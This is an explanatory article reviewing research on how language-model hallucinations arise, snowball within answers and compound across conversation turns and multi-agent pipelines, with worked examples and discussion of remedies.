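# How hallucinations spread through multi-round language-model pipelines, and how to stop them

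## What a hallucination is and how later rounds come to read it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It answers a question by continuing a text that contains it. Some of what it writes is false but reads like the rest. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is plausible but neither the model's sources nor established fact supports it.

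Many uses of language models call a model more than once. A chatbot answers, the user replies, and the chatbot answers again. A company may have one model collect figures, a second analyse them and a third write them up. Each call whose output a later call may read is a round, or turn, and a pipeline is a series of rounds in which later ones use what earlier ones wrote. An agent is a model with a role or tools, such as web search, that acts over several rounds. A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes, including its own earlier output. So a hallucination from the first round becomes part of the context for the second, mixed in with true statements.

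### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination in automatic one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the source. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source never mentions, as when another summary gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Annotators marked up summaries of 500 articles and found at least one kind of hallucination in more than 70% of the summaries, though the systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's.

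Extrinsic content can be true. One system dated the election to 2016, which is correct, although the article never mentions the year. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong, so a lack of support was a fairly good sign that a claim was false.

The source for a summary is obviously the document being summarized, but an open question often comes with no document, and researchers disagree about what should then count as the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's training data. Suppose those data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games that summer, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. It does count a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. It also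 counts the answer "Paris" when the user has supplied a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and has asked what the document says. The reason for separating hallucination from factual error, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), is that judging factual truth requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

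This definition is hard to apply because few people can search a model's training data. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) accepts the definition and works around the problem by making the model cite its sources. A second model then fetches each cited source and checks whether it exists and supports the claim.

How an error spreads depends less on its category than on what a later round has available to check it. A round with the source document in its context can catch a contradiction by comparing the claim with the source. If nothing supports a claim, there is no passage to compare it with, so the round has to search to establish that no evidence exists, and the search may miss something. An outdated fact like "Tokyo" can also spread through a pipeline just as an invented one does, whatever it is called.

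### Atomic claims

A sentence is too large a unit for tracking hallucinations, because it can contain both true and false claims. An atomic claim is the smallest statement in a text that a reader can check as true or false by itself. Suppose a town council asks a model for a short history of its library, and the model writes, "The Marlow Street library, designed by a local architect, opened in 1921." If the architect was local but the library opened in 1951, the sentence contains one true atomic claim and one false one.

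*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) bases a measure on this unit, which it calls an atomic fact. The score is the share of a response's atomic facts that a chosen source of knowledge supports. In biographies by the ChatGPT of the time, the average sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. With Wikipedia as the source, ChatGPT scored 58%. The score weights every atomic fact equally, so an opening date on which ten later statements will depend counts the same as a passing remark about the architect. This is a drawback for studying how errors spread.

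### Why models produce such claims

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to match the statistics of a large collection of text. The paper proves that a model that does this well must still make errors, even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times.

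Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Guessing is then worthwhile above 50% confidence if the penalty is one point, and above 75% if it is three.

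Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy in which a model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the average score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Plain accuracy, the figure usually shown on leaderboards, fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the remedy.

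OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can always abstain. But a model that developers have selected for its accuracy scores also tends to guess in the first round of a pipeline. If it has no reliable record of the library's opening date, it is likely to supply one anyway, and the second round receives "1921" instead of a note that someone should look the date up.

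### How earlier text enters the context

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. (One common way of splitting DEEPSEEK gives D, EEP, SEE and K.) For each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it, and picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

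Once the model has written "1921", the date becomes part of the text that every later probability depends on, just as the user's question and any documents they supplied do. The model can't go back and revise the date, but it can contradict it later in the text.

Ordinary software carries text from one round to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, meaning the model retains nothing from the previous call. To continue a conversation, the software sends the earlier messages again, including the model's own replies. In the guide's first example, each message consists of a role label, "user" or "assistant", and some text, and the developer has typed the assistant's line by hand. The label identifies the speaker but doesn't show whether anyone checked the content. A model could write "verified" beside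 the date, but it would generate that word by the same process as the date.

Thinking models write out private reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, newer Claude models keep this reasoning in the context on later turns by default, while most older ones drop it. Suppose a model noted in its reasoning that the date might be 1951 but left this out of its answer. If the model drops its reasoning, the next turn would start with only the answer's unqualified statement.

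### What a later round reads in each arrangement

A single long answer comes from one call, so it has no later rounds, but errors can still spread within it because later paragraphs depend on earlier ones. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, the share of supported facts was markedly lower towards the end for all three systems they tested. They suggest two likely causes: biographies open with well-documented facts such as nationality, and early errors lead to later ones. The decline alone isn't enough to separate these effects. Experiments on snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier one, are designed to isolate the second.

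In a conversation, the model reads the whole exchange so far before each reply. Fan and colleagues reproduce this in their benchmark by having a second model play the user. This second model reads the dialogue and asks a follow-up question, and the model under test then receives the full dialogue, including the new question. A real user may also object to a false answer, in which case the model reads both the answer and the objection before its next reply.

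When several models discuss a question, each reads the others' answers and revises its own. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's unsupported claim can become a false consensus as other agents repeat and endorse it. Treating this agreement as evidence is dangerous because the repeated claims aren't independent. If three models read "1921" in a fourth model's answer and repeat it, all four statements of the date come from that one answer.

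Chains of agents differ in how much information each agent receives. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, study a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text, with no source documents, confidence scores or record of where a statement came from. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) examines a design in which each agent reads the original prompt and the outputs of all the agents before it. The last agent in such a chain can notice that the third agent's wording departs from the first's, but this comparison will not reveal whether the first agent was wrong.

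An agent that searches and keeps notes has the most varied context, which includes search results, its own plans, and notes from earlier in the task. Its context is also the least stable, because a long task outgrows even the million tokens that current Claude models can take in. Anthropic offers developers three ways to manage this. Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. Tool-result clearing deletes old search results but keeps the record that a search took place. Memory lets the agent write notes to storage outside the context. Any of the three can separate a claim from its evidence, so that the agent still has a note reading "opened 1921" but no longer has the web page it misread. Dividing the work among several agents can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's own research system, according to a description that Simon Willison quotes on his website, each subtask has a separate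 context, and the lead agent saves its plan to memory in case its context exceeds 200,000 tokens and is truncated.

### Four things that can happen to an early false claim

Suppose the council passes the library's history through several more rounds to produce a leaflet. In the simplest case, the next round repeats the date, and the leaflet gives 1921 as the year the library opened. This is still only one error, although it now appears in two places.

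The date can also lead to new false claims. A model asked about the library's early years may write that the first readers included soldiers just back from the First World War. No record mentions them, but they fit a library that opened in 1921. *MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, measures this building on false claims separately from repetition. At each turn, a judge extracts the factual claims in a model's response and compares them with the clinical facts available so far. One measure tracks whether the model reuses unsupported claims as premises for later diagnostic reasoning. The separation is sensible because an invented allergy does less harm when a model merely repeats it than when the model uses it to choose a treatment.

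The claim can also change form. A later round writes that the library has served the town for more than a century. This follows from the false date of 1921, but the true figure is about 75 years, and anyone who searches the leaflet for the false date will not find it. In Singh and Pawar's chain, which works on company accounts, a false cost figure turns into a percentage and then into part of a story about the business.

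Finally, a round may correct the claim. An agent with access to the council's minutes finds 1951 and replaces the date, but this corrects only one atomic claim. Unless the agent also finds and corrects what earlier rounds built on that claim, the leaflet will give the right year but still describe First World War veterans queuing at the door.

All of these outcomes can happen to the same claim. A later round may also leave the claim out, which removes it from the leaflet but keeps it in the context for as long as the history remains. *Hallucination Cascade* describes errors somewhat differently, as persisting, attenuating, recovering or amplifying from agent to agent. These terms describe how the score given to each agent's output changes. That score can fall because most errors have gone, even if the one that matters remains unchanged, so following individual claims gives a better picture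 of how an error spread.

A discussion can also fail without any false statement, by gradually drifting away from its question. This is called topic drift. Suppose the council had asked several models whether to renovate the library or replace it, and they discussed the building's design, then the architect's other work in the town, then the history of the style. Every sentence may be true, but the council still has no answer. A fact-checker that checks each atomic claim would miss this problem, because finding it requires comparing the discussion with the council's question.

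## How a model builds on its own false statement within one answer

To show snowballing, an experiment has to find later errors on facts the model can otherwise get right. A drop in accuracy towards the end of a biography is not enough, because the later facts may be more obscure.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) looked for such errors with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. The second was about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given university, and none had. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and the model had to work out whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. To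 justify a wrong answer, a model would therefore need something specific and checkable, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight.

Like people, the models of 2023 often said yes or no before explaining. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" for 95.67% of the questions, and ChatGPT's for 98.40%. But a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before each token, and theoretical results suggest that finding a route through a large enough map, or testing whether a large enough number is prime, takes more. For such problems, the first token is partly a guess. Once the guess is in the context, the most coherent continuation is an explanation that supports it.

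ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong on average and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session, without the first answer, and asked only about the supporting claim, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Only these count as snowballed. The others may reflect ignorance, as when GPT-4 wrote that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College and repeated the mistake in the new session.

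The averages combine very different results. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors. The test also focused on false claims, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The flights are the most convincing case, because the full timetable was in the context both times and the model misread it only after committing to an answer.

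### Asking for the reasoning first

If these errors come from answering too early, a prompt that delays the answer should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors contained a snowballed claim. A model can also make a false statement partway through its reasoning and then build on it. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then planned a route using the nonexistent third flight.

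Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in a later version of the same paper, found that the remedy did nothing for LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, whose error rate stayed at about 67%. It also failed when they combined three problems into one question, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. With the same step-by-step prompt, the models again committed to answers before working them out, and GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong.

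Changing how the software picks tokens didn't help either. More random sampling barely changed the error rates. Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations instead of one. With ten candidates on LLaMA2, it reduced errors on primes but increased them on senators, leaving the average unchanged. The researchers suggested training models on text in which a retraction follows a wrong solution. Finished documents rarely contain such retractions, because writers delete their mistakes.

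### Disagreement with a stronger model

Few people ask a chatbot about the prime numbers and flight tables that are convenient for experiments. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studies ordinary long answers from three families of open models, Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3, all run with thinking switched off. A Claude model with web search split each answer into atomic claims and looked for evidence for each one.

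The analysis compares the model with a stronger reference model, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. Both read the same text so far. Let p_M(x) be the probability that the model gives to a candidate token x, and p_O(x) the probability that the reference model gives to it. Their disagreement about x is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Averaging over the tokens that the model might pick, weighted by p_M, gives two terms:

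E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

This is the ordinary identity for the mean of a square. E[δ] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and its square is the squared bias. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk".

Suppose a model has written "The library opened in" and the next token is either 1921 or 1951. The model gives each year a probability of 50%, while the reference model gives 1921 10% and 1951 90%. With natural logarithms, δ is 1.61 for 1921 and −0.59 for 1951, so the squared bias is 0.26 and the variance is 1.21. The models differ modestly on average but much more on the individual years, and the first model has to write one of those years.

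The model's own uncertainty is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H(p_M) = −Σ p_M(x) log p_M(x). It is high when many tokens seem possible and close to zero when one dominates. Entropy is part of the bias, because E[δ] equals −Σ p_M(x) log p_O(x) minus H(p_M). The variance of δ expands into Var[log p_M] + Var[log p_O] − 2 Cov[log p_M, log p_O]. The first term depends only on the model's probabilities, so Chakrabarti's claim that the model could compute no part of the variance from them is slightly too strong. Computing the whole variance still requires the reference model.

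Chakrabarti aligned the answers of four Qwen3 models at the first token of the first unsupported claim. Entropy, bias and variance all jumped at that point. Entropy lost half of its jump within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens, while the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti's explanation is that entropy depends only on how predictable the next words are. After a false date such as "1921", a model can easily continue with "and soon became popular", so its uncertainty disappears. But the false date stays in the context, and the two models' predictions of what should follow from it continue to differ.

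Four or five tokens is still a short time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, standard deviation and entropy had almost returned to normal within a sentence or so. Standard deviation settled at 0.82, compared with 0.75 before the fabrication, and entropy settled at 0.63, compared with 0.57. Lingering variance might connect one false claim to the next, but it doesn't explain an error several paragraphs later well.

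### Reducing the variance

To test whether the variance causes later fabrications, Chakrabarti ran the reference model alongside the smaller one and intervened wherever the smaller model gave unusually little probability to the reference model's preferred token. For two tokens, the software replaced p_M with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement E[δ]. The squared term makes a token less likely the further its δ lies from μ. The software chooses λ to shrink the variance to a set fraction, such as half, and ν to keep the average exactly at μ. The penalty applies in both directions, so it also suppresses tokens to which the reference model gives a much higher probability. This is deliberate, since favouring them would amount to copying the reference model's answer.

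The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. It fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in Qwen3-14B and from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B. Increasing the variance gave no such benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is some evidence that the variance itself matters.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Four of the six models contributed only 20 to 23 answers each, and Chakrabarti picked the best combination of timing and strength for each model after seeing the results, which favours combinations that did well by chance. Chakrabarti calls the figures a ceiling and does not present the method as one to deploy. The method needs a stronger model running at every token, and anyone who has one could let it write the answer instead.

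A second version of the experiment intervened only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chakrabarti chose cases in which the second claim was false, so any disturbance that changed the claim would sometimes produce a true one. In Qwen3-8B's answers that mixed true and false claims, half of the claims that followed a fabrication were supported. Generating the second claim again without intervening might therefore have prevented as many fabrications as the intervention did in that model, which was 33% to 39%.

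### Semantic entropy and follow-on claims

Some hallucination detectors rely on a model's inconsistency. One of the best known, semantic entropy, samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c. The score is zero if every answer dates the library to 1951, and 0.69 if half the answers give 1921 and half give 1951. A high score means the model may be making the answer up.

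Chakrabarti scored each claim by taking 25 answers to the same prompt and having a small language-inference model sort them by whether they implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. In four Qwen3 models, the average score was between 0.255 and 0.365 for the first fabrication in a run and 28% to 34% lower for the fabrications directly after it. The detector was therefore weaker on these follow-on fabrications, which were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

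Chakrabarti thinks the model has become confident in its false account, but the way the detector works suggests another explanation. Each of the 25 answers starts from the prompt, so most never contain the original false claim. If one answer dates the library to 1921 and adds that returning soldiers were among its first readers, the other answers probably won't mention soldiers. Nearly all of them fall into the "neither" group, and a single large group means low entropy. The score can therefore be low because the claim appears in only one answer, however confident the model is in it.

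The paper also calls this kind of failure "invisible to the model itself", which may be true of next-token entropy, but a model has other internal signals. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to predict whether a piece of written reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. When asked, the models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for correct reasoning. These experiments tested reasoning rather than long factual answers, so they do not directly refute Chakrabarti, but they show that a model can write confident text while its activations contain a sign of error. Yuan and colleagues could not use that signal to correct the reasoning.

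### Whether bigger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti states in the abstract that bigger language models are less reliable. The evidence is that the hallucination rate rises over the course of an answer, and the relative rise is larger in bigger models. The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns are estimates calculated by applying the relative rise to the starting rate.

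| Model size (billions of parameters) | Hallucination rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The largest model hallucinates less at the end of an answer than the two smallest do at the start, and its final rate is well under half the smallest model's. This makes it the better choice for readers who want fewer false claims. In percentage points, the rate rises most for the 4-billion-parameter model and less for the two largest. The smallest model's rate starts at 63%, so it has little room to rise and can't double.

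The same problem affects the relative risk, the paper's measure of how one fabrication leads to another. It is the chance that a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, divided by the chance when the previous claim was supported. In answers that mix true and false claims, the relative risk rises from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. But a relative risk cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, which here is the chance that a claim is unsupported after a supported one. That rate was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the highest possible relative risks were about 1.35 and 3.4.

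The published rates allow a comparison without this ceiling. A preceding fabrication raised the chance of another by 6 percentage points in the smallest model and by 20 or 21 points in the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The odds ratio, which has no upper limit, is about 1.4 in the smallest model and between 2.3 and 2.4 in the others. So false claims cluster, but most of the apparent increase with model size is the gap between the smallest model and the other three. Some of the clustering may not be snowballing, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail.

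Spot checks can still mislead. Even if the first paragraph of an answer from the largest model seems sound when checked, the last paragraph may contain more than twice the first's share of false claims.

### False premises in long reasoning

Thinking models often revisit earlier steps in their reasoning, which could help them catch a false premise or give them more chances to repeat it. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined such reasoning on questions about internet protocols, for which official specifications provide the right answers.

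In one part of the audit, each question contained about three false statements. Of 863 such questions, the models consistently hallucinated on 484 and consistently rejected the errors in 92. Lu and colleagues dropped the rest. Even in the 484 hallucinated cases, the models rejected 45% of the planted statements in their reasoning, corrected another 29%, and adopted only 26%. The bigger problem was the false material the models added themselves. They added about five such items per chain of reasoning and adopted 56% of them. In some chains, the model correctly identified the error in the question and then invented facts that made the question's premise seem true.

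Reflection did not reliably help. When models hallucinated on questions that contained no planted errors, their reasoning included an average of 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 when they answered correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces errors. However, part of the difference is due to the hallucinated chains being longer. Per thousand tokens, the figures are about 6.6 and 4.3. The difficulty of a question may also cause both the extra reflection and the error.

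In the audit's more direct editing experiment, Lu and colleagues changed a step in hallucinated reasoning and let the model continue. The models accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome. In other cases the model accepted a correct step and then reached a false conclusion by another route, or rejected the edit and introduced new errors. Edits near the beginning had more effect than later ones. Semantic entropy did best of the seven detectors compared, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it could take two hours on an input of about a thousand tokens. It sometimes gave hallucinated reasoning a lower score than correct reasoning, because the model kept returning to the same false claim.

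### Recovery from a planted error

Several studies in 2026 tested whether models recover from an error by planting one in their written reasoning and making them continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, first tested Gemma-2-9B, a model without special training in reasoning, by corrupting one step in solutions it had got right. The error led to a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number made the answer wrong 64.5% of the time. The model followed the written step on hard problems because it needed that step to reach an answer, but it could solve easy problems without it.

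The figure for the harder tasks is probably too high. Human annotators checked a random sample and found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of difficulty stayed the same. Jia and Mu also tested a small thinking model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the error carried through in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases. But they planted those errors in the steps the model writes after its private reasoning, so the result doesn't show how it handles an error inside that reasoning.

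von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did test that, with nine open thinking models. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, added a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations. A model passed if at least five reached the right answer. Most models passed on nearly every problem, although the smallest did worse and early errors did more damage. The strongest models kept above 99% accuracy even after five faulty steps in succession.

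Expressions of doubt seem to play a part in this. A continuation typically began with something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after an error before returning to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, without adding any error, the share fell to about 7% and accuracy dropped more consistently than under any other intervention. A pipeline round that tidies up an earlier model's notes may therefore remove the hesitations that would have prompted a correction.

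These models had a great advantage, because the researchers used only problems that all nine could already solve. The models could also check a false mathematical statement against the problem they were given. A model that invents a library's opening date, with no source in its context, has nothing to check the date against.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared planted errors with ones that arose naturally. They inserted simple mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four thinking models. On school mathematics, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in less than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B corrected it in its reasoning in 43%. An uncorrected mistake doesn't affect a user who reads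 only a right final answer. But if the software keeps the reasoning in the context, a later round will still read the mistake, and so will any separate checker that tests each reasoning step.

The results were different for natural errors. The reasoning of the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong result on 17.5% of the original school problems, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. This measure leaves out any mistake that the model caught before its reasoning ended, so it understates recovery. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models recovered from failures that the study detected in their reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of cases, against 17.8% for models trained to follow instructions but not to think first. On LogiQA2, a logical reading test, the thinking models recovered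 less often than the others.

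## How mistakes in earlier turns raise the error rate of later ones

The more steps a task has, the more chances a model has to make a mistake. In the simplest model of this, each step succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what came before, and the model never corrects an error. The probability of completing n steps without a mistake is then pⁿ. To find the length H that a model completes with probability s, set p to the power H equal to s and take logarithms:

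H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete about 693 steps with the same chance of success, and at 90%, fewer than 7. When the error rate per step is small, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this reasoning to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and a 1,000-token answer has almost none. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks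 tiny on a test of short questions.

### Objections to exponential decay

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the pessimistic argument: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Dropping the last one is enough to keep the chance of being on track from falling to zero. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance per step of getting back on track, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Miranda proposes fitting a probability model of this kind to systems with an external checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, but reports no results. Even with recovery, the chance that the text never contained a mistake shrinks like pⁿ.

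Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate. Most tokens are easy to predict from their neighbours, and only a few "key" tokens carry facts or logical turns. In "The library opened in 1921", the year is a key token and "in" is not. They give the k key tokens one error rate and the other n − k tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

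If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have an error rate of 0.01%, the chance that the whole text is correct is 37%. It would be 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if key tokens always make up 9% of a text, the decay is slower but still exponential. The gentler decay that Arbuzov and colleagues predict requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which is their hypothesis, and the error rate of the other tokens to keep falling as the text gets longer. They describe the framework as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

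Measurements of AI agents have not settled the matter either. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that fits the success rate at task length t with exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and k is now a shape parameter. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6, which would mean that the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

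A failure rate that falls during a task would be good news for long pipelines, but the data can't show that it does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half of the tasks and at 20% per minute on the other half. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the failure rate seems to fall with length although it is constant within every task. Under Zhao's model of varying difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that the true k is at least 0.6, so the failure rate within a task could even be rising.

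In a task that Zhao built, Qwen3-8B made more errors on the same steps when they were part of a longer chain. The model, thinking before it answered, had to apply a series of small multiplications and additions, each using the previous result. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain. In a repeat with the model's recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short chain and 13.4% in the long one. These rates include only runs whose earlier steps were right, so wrong answers earlier in the output cannot explain the difference. Most of the difference came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

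### Planting mistakes in a conversation

An experiment that shows earlier mistakes cause later ones has to vary the mistakes while holding the length of the conversation fixed. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model replies with only the running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7.

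Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If a model writes 60 instead of 57 and then correctly updates 60 to −4, this counts as one mistake. The measure therefore counts only new errors, not those carried forward from earlier turns.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, which only requires looking up a number and adding it to zero. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect at lookup and addition when the researchers tested each separately, so the hard part was doing both while keeping track of a total. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

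The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. The conversation was equally long in each case, so the errors caused the additional drop. This effect is called self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate caused by seeing its own earlier errors in the context.

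Sinha and colleagues point to in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A conversation full of wrong totals provides such examples, and a model trained to produce a likely continuation may continue the pattern. This mechanism differs from snowballing within an answer, because a wrong total gives the model no reason to misread the next word's value.

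Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon H, because H counts only runs without a mistake, and such runs contain no errors for the model to condition on. Its effect begins after the first error. An appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this. If the error rate starts at q and each expected earlier error adds a fraction c to it, the error rate at step t is

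q_t ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches about 11% by step 50, and the expected number of errors over the 50 steps is about 2.1, compared with 0.5 if the rate stayed at 1%. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody fitted q or c to data. It also stops being valid once the predicted rate passes 100%.

### Larger models and thinking models

Larger models were much less affected by length. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning grows with model size, although part of the increase may be because a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose. A larger model is still useful, since it makes fewer errors in the first place and so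 has fewer to condition on.

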